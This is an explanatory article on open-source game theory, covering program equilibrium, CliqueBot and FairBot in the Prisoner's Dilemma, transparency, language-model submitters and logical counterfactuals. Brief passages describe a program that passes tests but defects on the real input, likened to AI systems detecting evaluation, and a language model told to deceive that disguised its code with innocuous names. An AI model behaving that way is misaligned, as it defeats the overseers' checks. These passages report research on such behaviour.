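# Choosing a program versus supposing a different output in open-source games

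## Games between programs that can read each other

In an open-source game, each player submits a computer program, and each program reads the other's code before returning an action. Game theorists study these games because programs that can read each other can sustain cooperation where players who pick their moves separately cannot. Judging whether a player did well requires comparing what happened with an alternative, and an open-source game offers two. The player might have submitted a different program, or the same program might have returned a different action. These alternatives are the same in an ordinary game, where the player chooses the action directly, but they differ in an open-source game, where the player chooses a program that then returns the action.

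### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example starts from the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts, in separate cells, to confess. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. This table gives the payoffs, the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
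| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, call these numbers the traditional ones, though the argument needs only their order. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection earns more either way, so in game theory terms it strictly dominates cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that a player needs to know only their own payoffs to follow this reasoning. So both players defect and earn 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each have earned from mutual cooperation.

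The argument varies one player's action while the other's stays put. That is fair when neither can see what the other is doing.

### Submitting programs instead of actions

A program game is a second game built on this base game. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe it as a game between designers. Each designer picks a program, and each program receives the other's source code as a text string and returns C or D. The payoffs for these two actions come from the base game's table.

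Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write run(p ‖ q) for the action that program p returns when it reads program q. The outcome of submitting p and q is the pair

(run(p ‖ q), run(q ‖ p)),

and each submitter's payoff is whatever the base game pays for that pair. Each program has to stop and return an action against every program that the rules allow. The rules also have to allow programs that ignore their input, which means the base game survives inside the larger one: two submitters who use only such programs are back in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma.

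A handful of programs recur throughout the literature.

- CooperateBot returns C whatever it reads.
- DefectBot returns D whatever it reads.
- CliqueBot returns C if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise D.
- FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It returns C if it finds one, and otherwise D.

A search through all possible proofs might never end, so DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a practical version of FairBot, stops searching at a fixed proof length. In an example from Critch and colleagues, a limit of ten characters is too short to prove even that DefectBot defects, while a billion is plenty.

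The next table gives the row program's payoff. Every entry follows directly from the definitions except the one for FairBot against itself, where cooperation follows from a theorem of mathematical logic.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

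No program in the table does best against every opponent. DefectBot earns 1 against CliqueBot, where a second CliqueBot would earn 3, and against FairBot it earns less than even CooperateBot, which always cooperates. The dominance argument fails for programs because it holds the other player's action fixed, and here that action depends on which program text one submits.

### Where the setting came from

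People had tried conditional strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma before anyone thought of using programs, but these strategies could contradict each other. If one player resolves to do the same as the other, and the other resolves to do the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both. When the strategies are programs, they either return a pair of actions or run forever, and one can find out which by reading the code.

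In an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*, R. P. McAfee, then at the University of Western Ontario, worked out a program that recognises its own text. Howard (1988) reached the same result independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and learned of McAfee's work just before his own paper went to press. Howard took the idea from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's text) written on their foreheads.

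Howard wanted a clean model of an argument that the psychologist Anatol Rapoport made in 1966. Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in identical positions must reach the same decision, so each should cooperate, since the other will then have cooperated too. Howard found this reasoning unusual and did not want to get into free will and backwards causation to assess it. He avoided those questions by replacing the people with programs.

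Howard first considered a program that simulates its opponent and responds to the result. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so he imposed a time limit and turned to self-recognition. His program, MIRROR, is CliqueBot under another name. It contains a quoted copy of its own instructions and checks that its opponent's text consists of those instructions followed by the same quotation. The appendix gives a 37-line version in BASIC. Howard then imagined a tournament of five MIRRORs and five unconditional defectors, each playing every other entrant once, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each defector scores 9 and each MIRROR scores 13, with the difference coming entirely from the four games each MIRROR plays against its copies.

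Tennenholtz (2004) named the central concept in *Program Equilibrium*. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs, such as two CliqueBots, where neither submitter gains by switching alone. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the idea and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) gave CliqueBot its present name in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. They disliked how few programs it cooperates with and used FairBot to widen the range.

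Critch, Dennis and Russell named the field open-source game theory. They also shifted its focus by arguing that one should understand what two given programs do to each other before asking whether their designers are in equilibrium, because even a single game can have a surprising outcome. Duclaux and colleagues have since written much of the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Language models have also made it possible to run open-source games in practice. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner have models write the competing programs, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) replaces formal proof with models that act as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code.

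### Text, policy, output and submitter

"The program" can mean several things here, and arguments about open-source games go wrong when the meaning drifts.

A program's text is the string of characters its submitter hands in. Tennenholtz traces the importance of this text to John von Neumann, who observed that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. CliqueBot uses both facts, since it is an instruction to compare two files.

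A program's policy is the function it computes, from each input it might read to the action it then takes. Jessica Taylor's essay *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) treats source code as one implementation of a policy. A given piece of code has only one policy, though many different pieces of code can compute the same one. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who researches the subject at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a program that runs in circles ten times and then cooperates, which has the same policy as CooperateBot despite having different code.

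Rewording a program can sometimes prevent cooperation. Oesterheld also imagined two people who independently write programs using CliqueBot's rule. One writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The sentences are equivalent to a human reader, but the two programs defect against each other. Filan noted in reply that they don't even compute the same policy, since each cooperates with its own wording and defects against the other's. An extra space in one of two otherwise identical programs would have the same effect. FairBot is much less fragile because it looks for a proof about what the other program does, and it can find one for programs written quite differently, even in another language.

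An output is what a policy returns on one input. CliqueBot returns C on its own text and D on any other. A single output reveals little about a policy, since CliqueBot and DefectBot, for example, both return D on CooperateBot's text.

The submitter chooses the program's text and collects the payoff. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, the submitter is a language model called Kimi K2. The model describes a strategy in plain words, then writes it in Python. The Python program plays ten rounds of the base game, after which the model reads the opponent's last program and the results and writes a new program. The model can therefore change its strategy between games, but it can't change a program during a game. The program also need not contain any reasoning about payoffs. CliqueBot, for example, only compares two strings.

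Howard anticipated the objection that two players with the same program are one individual, so nobody is playing a game. He answered that the programs could compare only the subroutines they use for the Prisoner's Dilemma and differ in everything else. A shorter answer is that the submitters are separate from their programs, since two people who submit identical files still receive two payoffs, and either could have submitted something else.

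### Two questions about one pair of programs

Suppose Ana and Ben submit identical copies of CliqueBot. Each program reads the other's text, finds a match and returns C. Ana earns 3 and might wonder whether she would have earned more by defecting.

Ana could ask the program-choice question, which is what would have happened if she had submitted a different program. If she had submitted DefectBot, Ben's CliqueBot would have read a text different from its own and returned D, and Ana would have earned 1. This case is straightforward because DefectBot is a file she could have sent, and the table of programs has an entry for it.

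She could instead ask the fixed-output question: *what would have happened if this same program, on this same input, had returned a different action?* Here Ana's file is still CliqueBot and Ben's program still reads it, but her program returns D. The table has no entry for this case, so it doesn't support leaving Ben's action at C and awarding Ana 5. CliqueBot returns C when it reads its own text, and supposing otherwise contradicts a fact about a computation. This kind of supposition is called a logical counterfactual. Ana's side defects in both of her suppositions, but Ben's program reads a different text in each.

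A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. A material conditional, "if A then B", is true whenever A is false or B is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the difference with the singer Janis Joplin, who died in 1970: if she were alive today she would metabolise food, but it is false that she would drive a Mercedes-Benz, given her views on consumerism. Read as material conditionals, both sentences are true because she is dead. Likewise, Ana's CliqueBot does not return D against Ben's, so "if it returns D, Ana earns 5" and "if it returns D, Ana earns nothing" are both true as material conditionals.

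The natural question depends on who is asking and when. Before the game, Ana has many files to choose from and none of them is running, so the program-choice question is the one she can act on. If she wants her program to defect, she has to choose one that defects and accept whatever Ben's program does after reading it.

By the time a program runs, its text has already been chosen. But some programs estimate what would follow from returning C and from returning D, then return whichever looks better. Those steps raise the fixed-output question within the program itself, before it has produced an output. Taylor describes an agent in this position as uncertain about its own action and therefore facing several possibilities, even though only one is consistent with its code.

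Ben's program has Ana's file as data and may be able to establish what the file returns, by running it or by proving something about it. It can also check how Ana's program would treat a different opponent. For example, Barasz and colleagues describe a program, PrudentBot, that checks whether its opponent would defect against DefectBot. That check supposes a different input, and it has a definite answer because a policy covers every input. But if Ben's program supposes that Ana's file returns D on its actual input, this is the fixed-output question again, now from outside the file, and anyone with enough computing time can run the file and see that it returns C.

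## What if I had submitted a different program?

The program-choice question has an exact answer once the base game's payoffs carry over to programs. Let u₁ and u₂ be the payoffs that the base game gives Ana and Ben for a pair of actions. If Ana submits p and Ben submits q, Ana's payoff is

U₁(p, q) = u₁(run(p ‖ q), run(q ‖ p)),

and Ben's payoff, U₂(p, q), comes from u₂ in the same way. To find out how Ana would have done with a different program p′, one works out U₁(p′, q) and compares.

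The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if neither submitter could have done better alone:

- U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q) for every program p′ that Ana could submit
- U₂(p, q) ≥ U₂(p, q′) for every program q′ that Ben could submit

This is the ordinary definition of a Nash equilibrium, with files as the choices. No player gains by changing their file while the others keep theirs. Tennenholtz stated it for any number of players and let programs return probabilities instead of definite actions, in which case the payoffs are averages. He gave a very low payoff to anyone who submitted a file containing errors.

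### One new file, two new actions

The letter p appears twice in the formula for U₁, first as the program that runs and then as the text that Ben's program reads. Replacing p can therefore change both players' actions. Ben's program stays the same, but its output can change because its input has changed.

The only false part of this supposition is that Ana sent DefectBot, which is an ordinary falsehood about what a person did, like supposing that she took a later train. We don't have to suppose anything false about a computation, because DefectBot is a different file from CliqueBot, and CliqueBot's output is as definite when it reads DefectBot as when it reads itself.

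Ordinary causal reasoning is enough to work out the effects of submitting a different program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a theory of rational choice that judges an act by its effects, not by what it is merely evidence for. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* explains how to calculate those effects with Judea Pearl's diagrams, which have an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. To suppose that a variable had been different, one sets it to the new value, ignores whatever normally determines it, and recalculates only the variables it affects, directly or indirectly.

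In the causal graph of a program game, arrows run from each submitter's decision to that submitter's file, from both files to both actions, and from both actions to the payoffs. If Ana had submitted a different file, Ben's file would stay the same because it isn't downstream of hers, but his program's action is, so it would have to be recalculated. Arbital's essay goes on to argue for a rival to causal decision theory, but the two theories agree here as long as Ben picks his file independently of Ana.

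The same method works when Ana doesn't know what Ben has submitted. She gives each program q that he might have chosen a probability P(q), and scores each of her own options p by the average

Σ P(q) · U₁(p, q),

summing over q and using the same probabilities for every p. Suppose she thinks Ben has submitted CooperateBot, DefectBot, CliqueBot or FairBot, and she is deciding between CliqueBot and FairBot. CliqueBot would earn her 2 more than FairBot against CooperateBot or CliqueBot, 2 less against FairBot, and the same against DefectBot. She should therefore submit CliqueBot if she thinks Ben is more likely to have chosen CooperateBot or CliqueBot than FairBot.

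### CliqueBot against CliqueBot

Now suppose that both have submitted CliqueBot, so each earns 3. The table shows what Ana would have earned with some other files.

| Ana submits | Ben's CliqueBot returns | Ana's program returns | Ana earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | C | C | 3 |
| CliqueBot with an extra space | D | D | 1 |
| DefectBot | D | D | 1 |
| FairBot | D | D | 1 |
| CooperateBot | D | C | 0 |

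No file outside the table does any better. Ben's program defects against every text except CliqueBot's own, which leaves Ana with 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates. A program that cooperates with probability x would earn 1 − x on average. Ana cannot earn 5, because her program would have to defect while Ben's cooperates, and the only program his cooperates with is CliqueBot, which cooperates when it reads itself. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium.

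Either submitter would lose at least 2 by switching. Two FairBots are also in equilibrium, given the theorem by which they cooperate. A sound proof system proves nothing false, so FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, and no replacement can earn 5. However, Ana could replace her FairBot with CooperateBot without losing anything, because she would still earn 3.

### The folk theorem

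CliqueBot's design works for other games and for other ways of dividing the gains. Tennenholtz proved this in what game theorists call a folk theorem, named after similar results about repeated games that circulated before anyone published them.

A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the other players can force on that player, even if the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because a player whose opponent defects can still earn 1 by defecting. A set of payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by independently randomizing over their actions, and individually rational if every player gets at least their threat point. According to the theorem, the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones.

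The proof builds a single program for whichever payoffs one wants. The program's text lists the probabilities each player should use to produce those payoffs and, for each player, the punishment that holds that player to their threat point. Everyone submits this text. Each copy compares the other texts with its own. If they all match, it uses the probabilities listed for the player it is acting for. If one player has submitted something else, it uses the punishment for that player. Ana therefore earns at least her threat point with the agreed text and at most her threat point with any other, so she can't gain by switching.

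We still need to show that no equilibrium gives a player less than their threat point payoff. This is easy with two players, because each can submit a program that ignores its input and plays whatever guarantees that payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that program is DefectBot, which always gets at least 1.

In a repeated game, players punish a defection in later rounds. Programs can punish a defection even in a game played only once, because each reads the other's source code before acting.

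The theorem also covers very unequal deals. Suppose the agreed text has Ben cooperate every time and Ana cooperate half the time. Ana then averages 4 and Ben averages 1.5. Ben has no better option, because any other file would make Ana's program defect and leave him with at most 1.

The result doesn't depend on software. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) describes a folk theorem that Kalai and colleagues proved in 2010 for conditional commitments of any kind. Critch and colleagues point out that Tennenholtz's programs can randomise while they run, whereas Kalai's commitments are deterministic and people randomise when choosing between them.

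### Which equilibrium to expect

There are so many equilibria that we can predict little about what Ana and Ben will do just from knowing they are in one. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium. DefectBot ignores its input, so nothing Ana submits can affect Ben's action, and the most she can earn against a defector is the 1 she already gets. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if a pair of definite actions is a Nash equilibrium of the base game, then the programs that always play those actions are a program equilibrium.

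If Ana and Ben both submitted CliqueBot, Ana could not have earned more by submitting a different program. The same is true if they both submitted DefectBot, even though she earns 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. Asking whether a different program would have earned her more takes Ben's program as given, so she can't use the answer to predict which program he will submit.

Ana and Ben might also fail to reach an equilibrium. If they submit CliqueBots with different wording, both programs defect, and either player would have earned 3 by copying the other's wording. But if both do this the next time they play, they swap wordings and both programs defect again. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that earlier work on program games focused on equilibria and neglected failures to coordinate on one. It allows players to be wrong about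 which programs the others will use.

One way to choose between equilibria is to ask which one a population would reach. Duclaux and colleagues studied eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They found every equilibrium, including those in which submitters pick their programs at random. Both programs always cooperate in some equilibria and always defect in others, and only one symmetric equilibrium lies in between, where both cooperate with probability 11/18.

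The researchers then simulated populations in which programs become more common when they earn more than average. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. In 955 of them, CooperateBot also survived, as did TitForTatBot, a program that does to its opponent whatever the opponent would do to CooperateBot. CooperateBot can survive because it has no disadvantage once everyone else cooperates.

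The outcome was slightly less certain when they added two "troll" programs, each of which cooperates with everything except one named target. DupocBot was one of the targets, and 2.5% of populations then failed to reach full cooperation. Population models can therefore favour one equilibrium over another, but which one they favour depends partly on which programs are in the population.

### Deviations that the other program can't see

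Cooperation between CliqueBots relies on Ben's program detecting when Ana changes hers. Duclaux and colleagues also studied what happens when it can't detect the change. In their model, a program receives a signal instead of its opponent's text. The signal is a set of probabilities for which program the opponent might be. With full transparency every program sends a different signal, and with no transparency they all send the same one.

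A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program p they might submit, every signal s their program might receive and every action x, there is some program r such that

- r sends the same signal as p, and
- r returns x when it receives s.

Such a player can make their program take any action without changing the information the other program receives. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the base game, leaving aside equilibria that involve randomising. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

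To see why, take any program equilibrium and let b be the action that Ben's program returns. Let x be Ana's best reply to b in the base game. By the definition, there is a program that sends the same signal as Ana's and returns x. If she had submitted it, Ben's program would have received the same input and still returned b, so she would have earned the most she can earn against b. Since she is in equilibrium, her actual program must earn that much too. The same argument applies to Ben, so each action is a best reply to the other, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of the base game is the outcome of some program equilibrium, because the players can submit programs that ignore their signals and return its actions.

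If Ana can deviate undetectably, she can change her own action while Ben's stays fixed, so the dominance argument for defection applies again. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player with this ability is enough to rule out cooperation. If Ana has it, the proof shows that her program must defect in any equilibrium, and Ben would then rather submit DefectBot than a program that cooperates.

Suppose, for example, that Ben's program sees only how Ana's behaves on a list of test inputs. Ana can submit a program that cooperates on every test and defects on the real input. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the worry that AI systems might recognise when they are being evaluated.

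Most real cases lie between full transparency and none, so the researchers ran experiments on that range. They adapted the same eight programs to work with signals. Each program considers every opponent it might be facing and cooperates if the combined probability of those it would cooperate with is high enough. With a caution level of 0.8, for example, that probability must be at least 80%. Transparency is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes.

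They built the signals in two ways. Behavioural signals make two programs hard to tell apart if the programs act alike against the rest of the set, and code-based signals do so if their source code has a similar structure. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution level | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Behavioural signals** | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
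| **Code-based signals** | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they keep cycling and both programs cooperate about 20% of the time. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so greater transparency makes cooperation possible but not the only stable outcome.

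The general trend is more reliable than the exact thresholds. The outcomes of some matches between these programs depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be, and the clean thresholds appear only under one answer to that problem. Under the other answer, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but at high caution levels cooperation also appears and disappears at lower transparency.

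*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found a related pattern in language models. The models typically defect in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma but cooperate more when they receive a higher score for how similar they are to their opponent.

### What the answer assumes

Ana can rely on her calculation only under certain conditions.

- *The submission is binding.* If Ana could submit CliqueBot, wait for Ben's program to cooperate and then override her own program's action, she would defect and earn 5. Ben would have no reason to trust her file. A commitment also has to be conditional to be of any use here. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided commitment produces mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Ana promised to cooperate whatever happened, Ben would earn more by defecting.
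- *The code on display is the code that runs.* If Ana can show any file while running any other, she has undetectable deviations, and the only equilibrium outcome left is mutual defection. Even honest players may find this condition hard to meet, since conditional commitments require them to reveal their strategies or source code, which *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* warns may be impractical.
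- *The submitters choose independently.* The comparison between U₁(p, q) and U₁(p′, q) keeps Ben's file fixed while Ana's changes. That would be a mistake if Ben chose his file after seeing hers, and it is open to dispute if the two submitters are copies of each other.

The programs must also be able to use what they read. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs of any kind received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored it and played randomly.

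### Language models as submitters

Language models are much better than those entrants at predicting what a program will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner collected 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6% of the programs. It still answered correctly for 84.2% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name.

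They then had Kimi K2 write the programs for both sides, in ten runs of ten games each. They told some copies of the model simply to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to use deception where it helped. The base game was either a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour.

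From the second game on, the submitters responded to each other. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classified only 9.9% of their new approaches as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The programs relied on reading code most in the first game, and less and less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they soon settled on simple strategies like tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

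Deceptive submitters did not do much better than their opponents, and all three types generally earned most when paired with a cooperative submitter. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate evolution between the three types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative submitters and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over the population.

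They describe these results as approximate program equilibria, but their test is much weaker than the formal definition, because it compares three sets of instructions instead of every program that someone could submit. The difference matters for tit for tat. Two tit-for-tat programs earn 30 points each over ten rounds, but a program that plays tit for tat for nine rounds and then defects earns 32 against tit for tat, so the original pair is not a program equilibrium. A program could prevent this by checking its opponent's code for a planned defection, but the models were moving away from reading code. Repeated play also lets players cooperate without seeing any code.

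In another experiment, closer to CliqueBot, they asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that decide whether to cooperate by looking for similarities in the opponent's code. It wrote the two sides' programs separately, so they could not coordinate on wording. Over ten runs of twenty rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. When both had cooperated in the previous round, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. This suggests that programs can cooperate without identical text, but some of the cooperation may be due to tit for tat, which the instructions suggested as a fallback.

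Showing the real code doesn't guarantee that the other side will understand it. In one Coin Game, a deceptive submitter planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move, and asked for innocent-looking function names and a decoy function to hide the prediction. The finished program makes the prediction using functions with plain names like "pick_target", but it has no decoy.

In Glass, players submit strategies in ordinary prose instead of code, and a language model decides how each strategy applies to the other. One player at a time either splits a sum of money equally or keeps it all. As in a program game, changing a strategy can affect both how its owner treats others and how others treat its owner. With a sum of 60, receiving one share makes up for giving about five. In a tournament of nine strategies, each also facing a copy of itself, the winner shared with any strategy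 that would share with it, giving eight shares and receiving eight. The strategy that never shared received only one share and came last.

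## What if this same program had returned a different action?

The fixed-output question leaves both files alone and changes what one of them returns. Suppose Ana submits p, Ben submits q, and

run(p ‖ q) = a.

What would Ana have earned if run(p ‖ q) had been some other action, with p and q exactly as they are? In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asked this more generally: for any program S that makes decisions, what are the consequences of S returning Y instead of Z on input X?

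Here there is no alternative program to run against Ben's, as there is in the program-choice question, and running p against q again just returns a. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses f for the agent's decision process. The agent asks what would happen if f(x) = c, when in fact f(x) = b.

The supposition is false in the way that incorrect arithmetic is false. A calculator that multiplies 123 by 456 shows 56,088. Its battery could have died, or someone could have pressed a wrong key, but no change to the machine would make 123 × 456 equal 56,089. Similarly, Ana's computer might malfunction and output D, but her program would still return C on that input.

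In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose that Ana's program, which returns C, returns D instead. If 1 stands for C and 0 for D, the program returns both 1 and 0, so 1 = 0. Multiplying both sides by a million and adding 3 gives 1,000,003 = 3. Ana earns 3, so she also earns 1,000,003. To get a sensible answer, we have to decide which other facts to give up along with the program's actual output, and the payoff depends on that choice.

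### Three answers for FairBot against FairBot

Suppose Ana and Ben submit identical copies of FairBot, so both programs cooperate and each submitter earns 3. What would Ana have earned if her FairBot had returned D?

| How to read the "if" | Ben's action | Ana earns | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold Ben's action fixed | C | 5 | Defect |
| Let Ben's action follow from Ana's | D | 1 | Cooperate |
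| Material conditional | Either | Any amount | None |

**Holding Ben's action fixed.** Ben's FairBot actually cooperates. If it still cooperated when Ana's program defected, she would earn 5. By the dominance argument, the advice would still be to defect if her program were unsure of Ben's action.

The justification is causal. Ben's program reads the text of Ana's file, and her program's output has no effect on his. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) sketches an agent that reasons this way. It simulates whatever parts of the game it can and treats the rest as unknowns, each with its own probability. Simulating a copy of itself would lead to the endless loop that Howard ran into, so it treats the copy's action as independent of its own and defects.

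Ana's and Ben's programs have the same code and read the same text, so holding Ben's action fixed has the drawback of supposing that the same computation returns D for her and C for him.

If we let Ben's action change with Ana's, the advice is to cooperate. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so if Ana's program had defected, Ben's would have defected too, and she would have earned 1 instead of 3.

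Dai distinguishes two kinds of consequences that a different output from S could have. They are computational for a program that calls S and uses the result, and logical for a program that never calls S but whose output is logically tied to S's. Ben's FairBot never runs Ana's file, so any effect on it is logical. The 2012 post gives its second agent an extra component that looks for proofs that two pieces of code return the same thing. Once it finds such a proof, the agent compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

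Ana can do better by cooperating even if Ben's action isn't certain to match hers. If his action would match hers with probability m, whichever she took, she earns 3m on average by cooperating and 5 − 4m by defecting. Cooperating is better when m is above 5/7, or about 71%.

In the actual game, a valid proof exists that Ana's FairBot cooperates, Ben's FairBot cooperates if it finds one, and valid proofs never prove anything false. These can't all remain true if Ana's program defects, so this reading still requires us to choose which to give up. If we give up the existence of the proof, Ben's program defects and Ana earns 1. If we give up the reliability of proofs, Ben's program finds the proof, cooperates by mistake, and Ana earns 5. It seems more natural to keep proofs reliable, since that is why anyone would submit FairBot, but this is a judgement about which piece of mathematics to alter,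 and we can't calculate it from the code.

**Using the material conditional.** As with Ana's CliqueBot, every sentence of the form "if it returns D, Ana earns this much" is true, whatever the amount, because the program doesn't return D. This reading doesn't require deciding what to hold fixed, but it doesn't help in choosing an action. A program that acts on whichever of these sentences it happens to prove can make a very bad choice, which is the problem of spurious proofs.

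Experience can't settle which reading is right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar point in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010): rival decision theories disagree about the results of actions that the agent doesn't take, and nobody can observe those results. The computer scientist Gary Drescher, discussing Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), concluded that different choices about what to hold fixed define different senses of "if". On that view, "what if my program had defected?" is incomplete until someone specifies the sense, and the question becomes which sense a decision-maker should use.

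### Controlling a program that has no inputs

A control problem usually includes a formula with a variable, and solving the problem means finding the best value for that variable. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) asked how an agent can control something that has no such variable.

Once both players in an open-source game have submitted their files, the game and the files together form one program that takes no inputs and always outputs the same payoffs. Nesov calls this a constant program. If Ana's file contains steps that compare payoffs, those steps are a small part of the constant program, and they are meant to raise an output that the code already determines.

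Nesov's example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent takes either the second of two boxes or both. The first box contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor predicts that the agent will take only that box, and nothing if it predicts that the agent will take both. Nesov writes the situation as a program, world(), that runs the predictor, fills the boxes, runs the agent and outputs the agent's winnings. The agent returns 1 to take only the second box and 2 to take both. The predictor's code doesn't have to resemble the agent's, as long as the two always give the same answer.

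Nesov thinks it is a mistake to rewrite world() so that the agent's action is an input, because that input would set the action but not the prediction. Changing it from 1 to 2 leaves the prediction the same, so taking both boxes appears to earn $1,001,000. But the prediction depends on what the agent's program returns just as much as the action does. He recommends instead working out from the code everything that depends on the agent's output.

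To do that, the agent proves conditionals about itself. Vladimir Slepnev had described a way to do this a few weeks earlier, in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010):

1. Search for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent returns A, then world() outputs U".
2. Find the proved statement with the largest U.
3. Return the A in that statement.

In Newcomb's problem, there are short proofs that returning 1 leads to $1,000,000 and that returning 2 leads to $1,000. The agent returns 1, and world() outputs a million.

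The agent usually can't calculate world()'s output in advance, but it can make a statement about its own output true by acting. When it returns 1, "the agent returns 1" becomes true, and the conditional it has proved then determines world()'s output. The other conditional, about returning 2, is true only because its "if" part is false.

These are material conditionals, but they are useful here because the agent must *prove* them before it acts. Suppose two copies of Slepnev's agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a proof that they return the same action. Each can easily prove "if I cooperate, I earn 3" and "if I defect, I earn 1", so both cooperate. "If I defect, I earn 5" is then also true, because neither defects, but neither agent has a proof of it to act on.

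The agent never discovers that most of the possibilities it considers are impossible, because it never finds two conflicting payoffs for the same action, assuming that arithmetic is consistent. Suppose it could prove both "if I defect, I earn 1" and "if I defect, I earn 5". Then it could prove that defecting implies a contradiction, and therefore that defecting earns a million. Given room for those extra steps, it would find the biggest number and defect. Once it defected, all three payoffs would have to be correct, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. Each option therefore looks like a coherent possible world to the agent, including the ones that logic rules out. Slepnev stresses that this holds even if the agent has its own source code and unlimited computing time.

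Looking coherent is a low bar, though. A commenter on Slepnev's post described a world that pays 1,000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2. Imagine an agent convinced that returning 1 pays only 1 and returning 2 pays 5. It returns 2 and earns 5, and both of its beliefs are true as material conditionals. It has lost 995 without believing anything false. (This agent gets its beliefs from a faulty sense of what is probable, not from proofs.)

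Slepnev also warns that the method works only for an agent's questions about itself. If Ben's program can prove that Ana's cooperates, it can also prove that Ben earns any amount whatsoever if hers defects. Ana's program avoids this problem only as long as it can't prove what it will do.

### Varying the output of a computation

Nesov's agent works out what depends on its output by proving theorems. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory represents this dependence in an extended version of Pearl's causal diagrams.

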